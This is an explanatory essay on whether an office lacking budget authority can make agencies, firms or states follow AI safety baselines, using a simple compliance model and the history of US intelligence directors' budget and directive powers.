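# Can a coordinating body without budget authority enforce AI safety baselines?

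## What a coordinating body is and how it can secure compliance

Governments that want common safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often ask one office to write them, while other organisations keep the staff and the money. A *coordinating body* is an office that sets or aligns rules for organisations it does not run. These organisations may be departments of the same government, regulators, private companies or countries, and they answer to different superiors. Whether such a body can make them comply without controlling their budgets is an old question in public administration, and much AI oversight now depends on the answer.

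Responsibility for AI oversight can be widely scattered, as it is in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach as of July 2025. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists ten oversight and advisory groups, whose duties are almost entirely to advise, coordinate and share information. The agencies that buy and use AI systems have their own heads and their own appropriations. If one of them skips a safety test because it would delay a launch, someone in a different chain of command has to find out and be able to impose consequences.

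The skipped test would be part of a *safety baseline*, the minimum set of safety practices that every covered organisation must follow. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the US budget and issues management rules to agencies, set one in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). An agency whose AI significantly affects people's rights or safety must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it in use and give people a chance to appeal. In *federated oversight*, separate organisations apply shared standards like these, but each keeps its own chain of command.

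### Who has to comply

A power's usefulness depends on whom it is used on. AI coordinators deal with agencies inside one government, private AI developers and sovereign states, which have very different things to lose.

A private developer has revenue, investors and competitors, so a regulator can hurt it with a fine or by keeping its product off the market. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) describes the standard theory that if regulators drive a persistent violator out of business, a firm willing to comply can take its place. The firm can also pass the cost of compliance to its customers, as long as its rivals face the same rule.

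Little of this carries over to a government agency. A fine on a public hospital falls on the same public the regulator is supposed to serve, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business, to use Konisky and Teodoro's example. Agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted environmental law over its Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative and court battles, and then won an exemption through legislation anyway. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal raised this kind of problem in *Can the government regulate itself?*, published in National Affairs in 1977, when they asked how far even an efficient and responsive agency can succeed if its goal requires another agency to change its behaviour. Unlike a company, though, an agency may share a boss with the coordinator, such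 as a president, who can order a department to comply or replace its head.

A sovereign state has no higher authority that can give it orders, and it needs no licence to operate. An order that binds every US federal department has no force over the French government. Most of a state's obligations are ones it agreed to, and it can often withdraw from them. A coordinator can still publish a critical review of the state or make membership of a useful group conditional on compliance, and other states can restrict its access to their markets.

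A lack of budget authority therefore matters only when the target depends on money that the coordinator might otherwise have controlled. This applies to government agencies and to regional governments that take central grants. It would make no difference with a developer funded by private investment.

### Four powers over money

In law, "control of the budget" covers several powers, and a body can have one without the others.

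The most obvious way to secure compliance is to decide what funding an organisation requests. A 2004 reform created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) with more budget power than its predecessor had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* authorises the DNI to "develop and determine" a combined intelligence budget, which then goes to the President for approval.

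*Budget certification* is weaker because the certifying body can declare a budget request adequate or inadequate but cannot itself change it. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*, the head of the White House drug control office tells Congress in writing whether an agency's budget submission includes enough money for the national drug strategy. A finding of inadequacy may embarrass the agency.

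Another way to secure compliance is to control the release of money that Congress has already appropriated. US officials call this apportionment, and it governs how much an agency can spend, when, and on what. The U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works* lets OMB's director use the budget process to hold agency heads accountable for their information technology, including by cutting apportionments.

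Finally, a body may be able to move money from one programme to another. How useful this power is depends mostly on the conditions attached to it. The DNI needs OMB's approval and must stay within yearly caps unless the department concerned agrees to more. The drug control director needs the consent of every agency affected, which makes the power a weak threat against any of them.

Deciding on, releasing and moving funds all change what an organisation can spend, so they count as budget authority. In practice, a body that can only certify lacks this authority.

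### Means other than money

A coordinator with none of these powers can still use directive authority, inspection and publication. *Directive authority* is the legal power to issue orders that other organisations must follow, so refusing one is a breach of law. Somebody still has to discover the breach and respond to it. Inspection can uncover breaches, and publication can supply part of the response. A coordinator can publish a list of organisations that missed a deadline without anyone's cooperation, and the list puts pressure on them if it is read by someone whose opinion matters to them. That reader is likely to be a legislative committee for an agency and a large customer for a company.

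Control of appointments gives a coordinator influence over individuals rather than organisations, because an official who needs its consent to get a job has a personal reason to listen. *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities*, an overview of the intelligence director's powers, covers appointments, staff transfers and tasking (assigning work) under separate headings from the movement of funds. This separation makes sense because a body could hold any of these three powers without having authority over a budget.

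Controlling market access is probably the most powerful way to make developers comply, because a company that cannot sell its product until it meets the baseline loses revenue for as long as it holds out. This does not work on an agency that has no products to sell.

All of these depend to some degree on backing from a superior. For example, the drug control director must notify any agency whose policies do not comply with its responsibilities under the national strategy, and must send copies of the notice to the President and Congress. The agency's head presumably worries more about the copies than about the notice itself.

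### A condition for compliance

Konisky and Teodoro assume that an organisation complies with a rule if complying costs it less, on balance, than it can expect to lose by violating. Spelling out the parts of that comparison gives a simple condition. An organisation complies when

**p × q × S + B ≥ C**

where C is what compliance costs the organisation and B is whatever it gains from complying for its own sake, such as fewer breakdowns or lawsuits. S is the loss that the coordinator can impose. The chance that the coordinator detects a breach is p. The chance that it then acts, and that its superiors, the courts and the legislature back it, is q. Multiplied together, p × q × S is the loss that a violator should expect. S, B and C have to be in the same unit, which could be money or just a rough score for trouble.

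Suppose complying with a rule costs an organisation C = 10, and the organisation sees no benefit to itself in the rule (B = 0). The coordinator threatens to cut its budget by S = 100, ten times the cost of complying. But the coordinator has only an even chance of spotting a breach (p = 0.5), and it would attempt the cut and succeed only one time in fifty (q = 0.02). The expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1, which is less than the cost of complying, so the organisation ignores the rule.

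Now suppose the coordinator has no power over the budget but routinely scans the organisation's systems from outside, with a modest consequence for every failure. Here S is only 15, but p and q are both 0.9. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 15, or about 12, and the organisation complies.

These numbers are illustrative, and different ones would favor different schemes, but they show which changes would help. Doubling the budget threat to 200 would raise the expected loss only from 1 to 2, still too little to secure compliance. For the original threat to work at the same rate of detection, q would have to rise tenfold, to 0.2. The scanning scheme would fail if its q fell below about 0.74. A very large S also tends to lower q, because officials hesitate to use a penalty that hurts bystanders.

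Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, describes that hesitation among US agencies, which have long been reluctant to cut off funds to state and local governments that break the terms of their grants. One common explanation is that a cut-off harms the people the grant should help. Pasachoff thinks agencies should use the threat more often, and notes that funding cut-offs, and threats of them, played a significant role in desegregating Southern schools in the late 1960s.

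That picture is now partly out of date. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) describes legal challenges to the Trump administration, which has terminated university grants, threatened research funding and put new conditions on awards. So q for a funding threat can rise steeply when a president wants it to, but a coordinating office cannot count on this because the decision belongs to the President.

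The most useful numbers on regulating public bodies come from environmental law. Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and public and private water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Relative to the average, the public plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to be out of compliance and about 20% more likely to be high-priority violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and 29% more monitoring violations. Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public plant or hospital that broke the rules. The absolute gaps are smaller than these percentages suggest (roughly one percentage point for air pollution). Only 137 of the roughly 4,300 public facilities were federal, so this is mainly evidence about local government and weaker evidence about what happens when one federal office tries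 to regulate another.

A second study is more encouraging. In the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied 2,515 facilities under the Clean Water Act between 1997 and 2016. Enforcement actions against government-owned facilities were associated with fewer violations afterwards, while private facilities showed no significant response. Regulators also took action against municipal treatment plants more often than against private facilities. Public bodies therefore seem to respond to pressure from regulators. The two studies differ on how often regulators apply that pressure, which is close to what q measures, and the frequency probably varies a lot between regulators.

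The condition also leaves out whether an organisation is able to comply. The municipal plants exceeded their discharge limits more often than private facilities did, and the results suggest that forces beyond the managers' control played a part. An organisation without the engineers or equipment cannot comply however large the expected penalty is, and punishing it may only leave it with less to spend on the problem. Assistance would do more. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) suggests remedies that include stronger incentives and more help for public agencies. For AI, that help could mean shared testing tools, which would lower C for every agency that used them.

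### Reported and verified compliance

The chance of detection, p, depends heavily on who checks. *Reported compliance* is what an organisation declares about itself, and *verified compliance* is what someone outside the organisation has checked. If a coordinator relies on reports alone, an organisation that breaks the rules can greatly influence its own chance of detection.

The difference shows up when outsiders check. In December 2023, GAO reported that federal agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in their inventories, and that some of the data were incomplete or inaccurate. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies to help them meet federal AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of the recommendations and the other 16 had implemented none. GAO's auditors could find the gaps but could not compel anyone to close them, which makes this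 a fair example of a high p with little power to enforce. Environmental regulators have the same trouble with self-reporting. Konisky and Teodoro cite a 2011 GAO audit that found states were underreporting drinking-water violations to the EPA.

Neither kind of compliance is the same as safety. Drinking-water law, for example, distinguishes monitoring violations, in which a utility fails to take samples or report results properly, from health violations, in which its water exceeds a contaminant limit or it omits a required treatment. The municipal wastewater plants in Earnhart and Jacobson's data were much more diligent than private facilities about reporting, but they exceeded their discharge limits more often. An AI agency could likewise have proof that it ran every required test on a system that then fails in a way the tests did not cover.

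## The US intelligence directors and the power over money

US intelligence comes fairly close to a before-and-after test of budget authority. Until 2005, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and coordinated every other intelligence agency, with little say over their money. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) then took over the coordinating job with much more say over the agencies' money. This isn't a clean test because Congress made the change in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were also pushing the agencies into new work, and because the DNI, unlike the DCI, does not run the CIA. But most of the agencies and their parent departments stayed the same, so it is possible to see which problems went away when the coordinator's budget powers grew.

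Both directors worked mainly through a single budget, which Congress renamed the National Intelligence Program in 2004. It pays for intelligence that serves more than one department, such as satellite imagery. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes it from the Military Intelligence Program, which covers the tactical needs of the armed forces. The request for 2027 is $81.9 billion, according to a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The programme covers the whole cost of the CIA and ODNI. Most of the DNI's difficulties arise because the rest of the money goes into the budgets of departments such as Defense and Justice.

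### Why the DCI was weak

Under the DCI, the Secretary of Defense controlled an estimated 85% of the intelligence budget, according to *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011). The Defense Department housed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, as well as the agencies that run spy satellites and analyse their images. Critics complained that these agencies paid more attention to the armed services than to national policymakers.

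Caryn Wagner's *Managing IC Resources Before and After IRTPA* (2024) describes the DCI's position from the inside. (IRTPA is the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, the 2004 law that created the DNI.) Wagner managed the DCI's coordinating staff in 2004 and then became the first chief financial officer of the National Intelligence Program. She later headed an intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security, so she has worked both for the coordinator and for a department it coordinates.

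Her staff had to assemble one budget from agencies in six departments. Defense planned five years ahead, as the DCI did. The other five departments budgeted one year at a time and finished earlier in the year, and different congressional subcommittees funded them. While drawing up the budget, the DCI could move money within Defense but not between departments. The staff therefore made little effort to shape budgets outside Defense.

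*Statutory Authorities* describes the restriction slightly differently, saying that a DCI could transfer funds if none of the affected parties objected. The practical effect was probably much the same, since a department that stood to lose money could object.

Defense usually accepted the DCI's budget decisions. When it refused, the dispute went to OMB and sometimes to the White House, often over expensive satellite systems. The DCI therefore had some influence over the department with the most money, but only until Congress had appropriated the funds and OMB had released them to the departments. An agency could accept one of the DCI's priorities in the budget request and then neglect it when spending the money.

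The coordinating staff was also short of people, because it relied on the intelligence agencies to lend it staff and they left many of these posts empty. Wagner thinks the worst effect was a lack of expertise on specific programmes. Leaving posts empty is an easy way for an agency to resist a coordinator, because the agency never has to refuse an order and the coordinator ends up knowing too little to challenge the agency's figures.

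The CIA could resist budget changes even more easily. The DCI was its own head, so it could stop almost any change it disliked by lobbying the DCI in person. The other large agencies resented this. The staff failed with the CIA because the DCI would not back them. More legal power over money would not have helped, because the DCI already had full authority over the CIA's budget and management.

Congress had already tried raising the coordinator's status. A 1996 law created a deputy director for community management and three other senior posts below it. The reformers had also recommended powers much like those Congress eventually gave the DNI, but the law left them out. Wagner, who worked in the new structure, thought it had done little to solve the old problems.

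### The alternatives Congress turned down

The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025) recounts that in July 2004 the national commission on the September 11 attacks recommended a new director who would not also run the CIA and would have authority over intelligence appropriations. In August, before Congress acted, President George W. Bush issued an executive order that gave the existing DCI clear authority to build the national intelligence budget, and to monitor spending and start moving money during the year. Wagner's staff were pretty happy with the order, but Congress wanted a law.

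Some members of Congress wanted a Department of Intelligence, which would have taken the NSA and the two satellite agencies from the Defense Department and combined them with the CIA. Putting most of the money and staff under one head would have removed much of the coordination problem. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld worried that any new power for the director would be taken from his department, and he had a powerful ally in Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. According to Wagner, the idea was never seriously considered.

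A more modest option would have left the agencies in their departments but had Congress appropriate the intelligence money separately, as one account. Depending on the details, the new director might have been able to move funds between departments while building the budget. The director would also have sent OMB the documents that release the funds, and so could have withheld the money or attached conditions to it.

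The plan would have required publishing the total size of the intelligence budget, which Bush and others opposed. The drafters settled on an idea from John Schuhart, one of Wagner's colleagues. The money would stay in the departments' budgets, but OMB would release it "at the exclusive direction" of the DNI. This gave the DNI some of the control that a separate appropriation would have provided.

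The secrecy objection did not last long. Because of a law passed in 2007, ODNI now publishes the total requested each year. Congress still hasn't created a separate appropriation, so secrecy was probably not the main obstacle.

### What the 2004 law changed

Wagner considers the power to "develop and determine" the national intelligence budget the DNI's most important gain. The old law had let the DCI only "facilitate" the budget's development. The DNI issues guidance, the agencies submit proposals for the coming year and the four after it, and the DNI decides. Department heads can attach comments when the budget goes to the President, but they cannot change it. Under the law, a Joint Intelligence Community Council advises the DNI on the budget, though a Senate Intelligence Committee bill of May 2026, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would abolish it. The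 DNI has much less power over the military programme, where the Secretary of Defense decides and the DNI, like the DCI before, only takes part.

The DNI's control over the release of funds was entirely new. According to *Statutory Authorities*, the DNI can withhold money from an agency that ignores the DNI's spending priorities. The DNI can also direct how a department divides the funds among its agencies. If a department's comptroller disobeys, the DNI must report it to the President and Congress within 15 days of learning of it. Wagner and OMB worked out how to restrict what an agency could do with the money by adding footnotes to the release documents.

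Under the U.S. Code, the DNI's power to withhold funds is subject to the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which restricts the executive branch's ability to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. A DNI can delay an agency's funds, but probably could not freeze them for long as a punishment without opposition in Congress.

The DNI can also move money after Congress has appropriated it, with OMB's approval and after consulting the affected department heads. A DCI could not move the money if one of them objected. The money must go to a higher-priority intelligence activity, and the transfer cannot end an acquisition programme unless the department head agrees.

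Without that agreement, the transfers out of any department or agency in one year must also total less than $150 million and less than 5% of its national intelligence money. The 5% limit is tighter for an organisation with less than $3 billion in the programme, and the $150 million limit is tighter for a larger one. An organisation with $40 billion could lose less than 0.4% of it this way. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* lists twelve laws that changed this part of the code between 2010 and 2025. None changed either limit, so inflation has reduced the real value of the $150 million since 2004.

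The DNI's power to stop transfers is stronger. No one may move national intelligence funds to another purpose unless the DNI approves or the move follows procedures the DNI has set. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Evaluation (IPPBE) Process* (2021) describes the money as "fenced" inside the departments' budgets. This protects the DNI's priorities by keeping departments from quietly spending intelligence money on other needs, but it does little to make an agency do something new.

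A department head needs the DNI's concurrence before filling certain senior posts or recommending candidates for them to the President. These posts include the heads of the NSA and the two satellite agencies, and the senior intelligence officials at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and several departments. DCIs had a weaker say over fewer posts. If the DNI refuses, either side can take the matter to the President. A determined Secretary of Defense might win the argument, but an ambitious official still has a reason to stay on good terms with the DNI.

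The 2004 law also let the DNI transfer staff between agencies for up to two years, under procedures agreed with the departments. The DCI had been able to do this for one year, and only if nobody objected. In December 2025, Congress repealed the DNI's power to transfer staff, along with the power to set up new intelligence centres, but did not change the main budget powers.

### Section 1018

In return for the DNI's new powers, the Pentagon's supporters in Congress got Section 1018 of the 2004 law. It required the President to issue guidelines so that the DNI would use those powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of department heads.

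Those responsibilities can conflict with the DNI's. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Defense pertaining to National Intelligence Program*, the Secretary must ensure that the budgets of Defense's intelligence agencies are adequate for the department's overall intelligence needs. If the DNI decides to cut an NSA programme that military commanders use, the DNI has the legal power to determine the budget, but the Secretary can reply that the cut stops the department from meeting its legal obligations. Section 1018 seems to give the Secretary grounds to object without settling whose authority prevails.

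The guidelines might have settled it, but *Statutory Authorities* reported in December 2011, seven years after the law passed, that no president had issued any. Bush revised the main executive order on intelligence in July 2008, through the White House's *Executive Order 13470* (2008), partly to clarify the DNI's powers. The revision may have served some of the guidelines' purpose, but *Statutory Authorities* mentions the order and still says that no guidelines had been issued.

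Some observers took the silence as a sign that DNIs had never pushed hard enough for Defense or anyone else to ask for the guidelines. Others thought any guidelines could weaken the DNI. If both were right, a cautious DNI had good reason to leave the question alone. But while it stayed unsettled, nobody knew how far the budget powers reached, and such uncertainty tends to favour the side that already controls the money.

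### The FBI's extra money

Before 2001, few people cared that the DCI had no real control over intelligence budgets outside Defense. It mattered a lot afterwards, because the FBI and the new Department of Homeland Security had become central to counterterrorism. Wagner's office tried to use the DNI's new powers at these agencies. Between 2005 and 2007, it once shifted national intelligence money from the Defense side of the budget to an intelligence capability at the FBI.

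In the final budget, the FBI's intelligence capability got its increase, but the money came out of law enforcement and the FBI's total did not change. Wagner's office had not intended this, and she writes that it won no "hearts and minds" at the FBI.

Some made-up numbers illustrate what happened. Suppose the FBI has a budget of 100, with 20 for intelligence and 80 for law enforcement. The DNI's office moves 5 from a Defense programme to the FBI's intelligence line, so the FBI should now have 105. If its total stays at 100, intelligence gets its 25 and law enforcement drops to 75. On paper the DNI's decision has been carried out, but the extra 5 has come from the FBI's own law enforcement budget.

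The cause was how OMB builds the budget. OMB has five resource management offices, each with its own ceiling for the departments it handles, and national intelligence money falls under three of them. To give the FBI a real increase, one office had to lower its ceiling so that another could raise its own by the same amount. Wagner's office lacked the procedures and relationships to arrange this, which went against OMB's normal practice. The DNI had authority over the intelligence part of the FBI's budget but not the total.

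Spending caps later made this kind of transfer even harder. The Budget Control Act of 2011 set one limit for defence and another for everything else, so extra money for the FBI had to fit under the non-defence limit even if it came from Defense. The caps expired in 2021, and Congress brought them back for 2024 and 2025. Wagner's transfer failed before the 2011 act, because of OMB's divisions alone.

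An AI coordinator could easily run into the same problem. It might win money for safety testing in a department, but if the department's total budget stayed flat, the money would come from the department's own programmes. The department would then have a new reason to resent the baseline.

The 2004 powers had more effect on an organisation with no other source of money. When Wagner moved to Homeland Security in 2010, the national programme paid for her office's entire budget. ODNI's lawyers held that none of that money could go on domestic terrorism without a foreign connection. The FBI paid for such work from its own departmental funds. Wagner's office had no other funds, so it continued with a limited amount of analysis, which she now thinks was too little. She set up a second budget outside the national programme, but it did not last under her successors. ODNI's lawyers apparently found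 a way to accept the work later.

The coordinator's rule therefore affected the two organisations quite differently. It held back the one that depended entirely on the coordinator's money, though even there the office kept doing some of the work because it saw it as part of its mission. A coordinator with authority over a fund should expect to have much less influence over an organisation that can fund its own work.

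### Clapper and the FBI agreement

James Clapper, DNI from 2010 to 2017, had once supported a Department of Intelligence. As DNI he wanted to consolidate all the national intelligence money, or at least Defense's share of it. Wagner writes that he came close with the Defense share but could not win over the House and Senate subcommittees that fund Defense. The subcommittees cited counterintelligence concerns and also feared losing control of the money, because Congress had created a new subcommittee for military construction when it gave military construction its own appropriation.

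For a while, Clapper's office also managed to move some Defense money to intelligence agencies in other departments after Congress had appropriated it. When the same subcommittees noticed, they refused to support any more such transfers. The DNI's transfer power was legal, but it depended on people in Congress who could make life difficult for anyone using it.

Clapper did better when he asked to review budgets before they were final. He negotiated a memorandum with OMB and the FBI that guaranteed the DNI such a review of the FBI's budget. The FBI has the sixth-largest share of the national programme, and Wagner considers it the most important agency outside Defense for counterterrorism. Clapper also had every programme manager brief him on how they had followed his guidance, while he still had time to raise objections with the department or OMB.

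These arrangements gave the DNI no new power over money, but they did address what went wrong in 2005–7, because a DNI who sees the FBI's total before it is final can ask why it hasn't gone up. They also made the DNI more likely to detect problems when they were easiest to fix. Wagner reports that ODNI's insight into programmes outside Defense improved dramatically after 2004, even though its control over their budgets did not.

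Intelligence spending has remained difficult to trace. In March 2022 Congress required the DNI to ensure that agencies, including the FBI, structure their programmes so that the money is traceable. According to a 2026 House bill, a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents sent to the committees. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that only one part of the intelligence community has ever received a clean financial audit, although agencies have had to produce audited statements since 2014. A DNI can hardly withhold money from an agency for neglecting a priority without knowing how that agency spent its funds.

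### Weak powers or unused ones

One reading of this history is that the DNI's powers were still too weak. Michael McConnell, the second DNI, reportedly told a conference in April 2007 that he lacked the authority to lead the agencies because all except the CIA belonged to other departments. The administration asked Congress for stronger powers that month. When the third DNI, Dennis Blair, resigned abruptly in 2010, some people questioned whether anyone could do the job. Congress added several powers that October, including the right to review an agency's failures. Wagner thinks DNIs have done about as much as they can under the 2004 law without new legislation or a specific push from the White House, and she considers both unlikely.

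The other reading is that the directors had enough power and did not use it. The House Intelligence Committee complained at the time that the DNI had not taken "a more directive role" and had been inconsistent about whether ODNI was there to coordinate the work or carry it out. McConnell conceded that the law had significantly strengthened his position and that intelligence leaders had not fully explained the new powers to the agencies. Some people had similarly said that the DCIs gave way too readily to the Secretary of Defense.

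Outside Defense, Wagner's evidence mostly supports the first reading. Her office tried to move money to the FBI and Clapper tried to consolidate the Defense funds, so neither case shows a lack of will. The obstacles were OMB's divisions and the congressional subcommittees, which a bolder DNI would also have faced.

The second reading is more persuasive on withholding. This power looks more like a punishment than any of the others granted in 2004, yet Wagner describes the footnotes that restricted funds and mentions no case in which a DNI cut off an agency for disobedience. The power may still have had an effect, since an agency may give way to avoid a penalty that is then never imposed. But the lack of cases fits the condition set out earlier. The DNI could now threaten a large loss but remained unlikely to carry out the threat, because OMB, Congress or the President might not back it. A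 director who expects to lose will not try, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from timidity.

Relations with Defense are the part of the record that least fits the idea that budget authority is what counts. In 2007 McConnell and Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the department's top intelligence official a second role under the DNI, and under Clapper the two offices began to issue joint budget guidance. Several DNIs have said that they had more influence over the military programme, where they have no final say, than over the parts of the national programme outside Defense, whose budgets the law lets them determine. Defense had a budget process that matched the DNI's, one senior official to deal with, and leaders who were willing to cooperate. The FBI and Homeland Security fitted the DNI's process much less well, and the DNI's formal authority over their intelligence budgets did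 not make up for this.

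## The Director of National Intelligence and shared standards

Besides drawing up a budget, the DNI writes common rules for the intelligence agencies, such as how analysts should express uncertainty and how agencies should test AI. These rules are closer to an AI safety baseline than a budget is, because an agency has to change its daily work to follow them and outsiders often can't tell whether it has.

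Many of the rules take the form of an Intelligence Community Directive, a written policy for all 18 US intelligence organisations. The people who set up the DNI's office soon found that they had to negotiate with agencies rather than simply give them orders.

### How agencies negotiate a directive

ODNI had to replace the directives that the DCIs had left behind. David Shedd, who was ODNI's first chief of staff and became its head of policy in 2007, writes in *Intelligence Reform* (2024) that agencies often resisted changes they believed would erode their authority. ODNI had to bargain with them over the new texts.

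The 2004 law made the bargaining harder because it required the DNI to get agencies to share intelligence but specified little about what the DNI could order them to do. A discussion about who should see a certain kind of report could therefore turn into an argument about whether the DNI had any right to decide.

ODNI's worst arguments were with the Defense Department, over three of its agencies that support troops in combat, including the NSA. With the United States fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, neither side could risk letting the troops down. They eventually settled these arguments by compromising on the wording of the policies, but Shedd concedes that the compromises left inefficiencies.

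The CIA saw any authority the DNI gained as its own loss, and Shedd wrote in 2024 that this had not changed. A dispute in March 2026 seems to support his view. According to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026), DNI Tulsi Gabbard wanted to take over In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm backed by the CIA, and the CIA was among those who objected.

ODNI's first leaders sought consensus because they doubted that orders would work. Hayden, McConnell and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the first two DNIs and the first deputy, write in *Leadership Reflections on the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* that the DNI had meaningful "direction, control and authority" only over ODNI's own staff. Negotiating gave the agencies a stake in the reforms, but it also delayed the reforms and gave agencies more chances to challenge the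 DNI.

Even a signed directive may leave agencies a lot to decide. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026), a very critical history of the office, describes ODNI's published directives as largely administrative. Many of them just tell each agency to write its own policy on a problem. An agency that lost an argument over a directive could presumably get some of what it wanted when it wrote that policy. An AI coordinator that left the details to agencies could likewise end up with 18 different baselines.

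### The order that took 16 months

Executive Order 12333 is in effect the operating charter of the US intelligence agencies. It dates from 1981, long before there was a DNI. McConnell's office worked for about 16 months to update it, and President Bush signed the revised order on July 30, 2008.

Shedd remembers the revision as "herculean", with every department and agency involved. It was slow for the same reason as the directives, but more was at stake. A change to the charter could determine which agency had authority over an activity for decades, so each agency had good reason to fight over the wording. Much of the resistance came from working-level officials, who could keep raising objections without their bosses ever having to refuse the President.

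According to Hayden and colleagues, the President's Intelligence Advisory Board persuaded Bush that the update was important. Bush then called a meeting of the National Security Council and told its members bluntly that he wanted the update done promptly. The resistance faded, and he signed the order.

The meeting did not change the DNI's budget powers, but it showed the agencies that the President would back the DNI. That backing is part of q in the condition for compliance, the chance that a coordinator acts on a breach and gets support. Bush may not deserve all the credit. The agencies had already spent months bargaining for what they wanted, and some may have been ready to settle. Shedd also credits the White House staff who supported the work throughout.

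Bush seems to have understood this kind of influence. He told McConnell to attend every morning intelligence briefing in the Oval Office, and McConnell replied that he didn't need that much exposure. Bush said it was "all about 'informal authority' and your relationship with me". If other officials saw that the DNI was the first to arrive and the last to leave, they would respond accordingly. But Hayden and colleagues also warn that supporting the White House day to day can leave a DNI too little time to manage the agencies.

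### Blair's fight with the CIA

Dennis Blair, the third DNI, sought the final say over who served as the main US intelligence representative in each foreign country, but without that backing. The CIA's chief of station in the country has traditionally held that role. According to Curlee and Feinberg, Blair's predecessors had wanted the same authority but realised that they would probably lose.

Blair's opponent was the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, who had decades of experience in the governing party and was close to both the President and the Vice President. Blair lost, and Curlee and Feinberg think the defeat used up most of the political capital that the first two DNIs had built. Blair later resigned abruptly, in 2010.

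The law gave Blair at least an arguable case. As Hayden and colleagues explain, it had the DNI oversee how the agencies coordinate their relations with foreign intelligence services. It gave the CIA's director the same job under the DNI, without defining what the DNI could direct. Panetta's political standing probably mattered more than the law's unclear wording.

A public defeat can also weaken a coordinator in later disputes. If agencies see the DNI lose once, they will expect the DNI to lose again, so q falls even though the law has not changed. Curlee and Feinberg believe this happened to ODNI, although they do not name a directive that an agency ignored as a result. They blame Blair for starting the dispute. But a DNI who avoids all such disputes leaves agencies to guess how far the President's support extends.

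### Analytic standards

Directive 203, probably ODNI's best-known rule, sets standards for written intelligence analysis. One reason for such standards was the intelligence failure over Iraq. A presidential commission found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, partly because analysts overlooked information that did not fit their assumptions.

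The directive requires training and gives all the agencies a common vocabulary for probability. If one agency calls a coup "likely" and another calls it "unlikely", the reader knows that they disagree and aren't just using words differently. Curlee and Feinberg accept that these changes modestly improved matters. They add that the directive's main ideas differ little from those in a 1949 book by Sherman Kent, often called the father of intelligence analysis.

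They mean this as a criticism, but it helps explain why the agencies went along. Analysts already believed in most of these principles, so following the directive took little effort and brought some benefit. Some breaches are also fairly easy to spot, because intelligence reports circulate among other agencies and any reader can notice when a report uses the wrong term for a probability.

Joint work may also have helped. Hayden and colleagues saw the clearest change of mindset in the President's daily briefing and in National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' formal joint assessments. Analysts from across the agencies now contribute to both more regularly. An agency that wants the President to read its views has a reason to write in the common format.

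Checking whether a report's reasoning is sound is much harder, because the reviewer needs access to the secret sources behind it. Neither Curlee and Feinberg nor Hayden and colleagues say how many reports meet the standards. They base their judgments on experience and reading, and an outsider can't turn those judgments into a compliance rate.

The standards also depend on the DNI's conduct. Curlee and Feinberg recount a dispute in 2025 over an assessment by the National Intelligence Council, which is part of ODNI. The council had found that the Venezuelan government had not directed a criminal gang to enter the United States, a finding that undercut the administration's case in court. Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the council's chair to "rethink" the assessment, and Gabbard removed him when he refused. The 2004 law requires the DNI to provide intelligence "independent of political considerations".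 It also created an ombudsman for analysis, but the ombudsman answers to the leadership that would apply such pressure.

The DNI had full control over the council, though not over the CIA or the NSA, and could remove the council's chair at once. More authority over the agencies would make it easier for a DNI to enforce the standards, but also to override them. A coordinator with strong powers over AI testing could likewise pressure testers to pass a system that the coordinator's superiors wanted.

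### Security clearances

Agencies are supposed to accept each other's security clearances rather than repeat the investigation, a practice known as reciprocity. Shedd called reciprocity an "unresolved challenge" in 2024, twenty years after the reform. Most agencies would benefit from quicker transfers, but they haven't fixed the problem.

Agencies most likely repeat each other's investigations because the agency that accepts a clearance suffers the consequences of a mistake. If it lets in a spy, it loses secrets and has to answer for the failure. Repeating the investigation only takes some time, and the employee and the old agency bear part of the inconvenience. Standards also differ. For example, the CIA and the NSA use polygraph tests in hiring, while some other employers of cleared staff do not.

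Proving that an agency has broken the rule is also difficult, because the agency can nearly always point to something in a person's file that justifies another look. A DNI who overruled the agency would share the blame if the person later leaked secrets. Extra money might pay for faster investigations, but it would not make an agency trust someone else's investigation.

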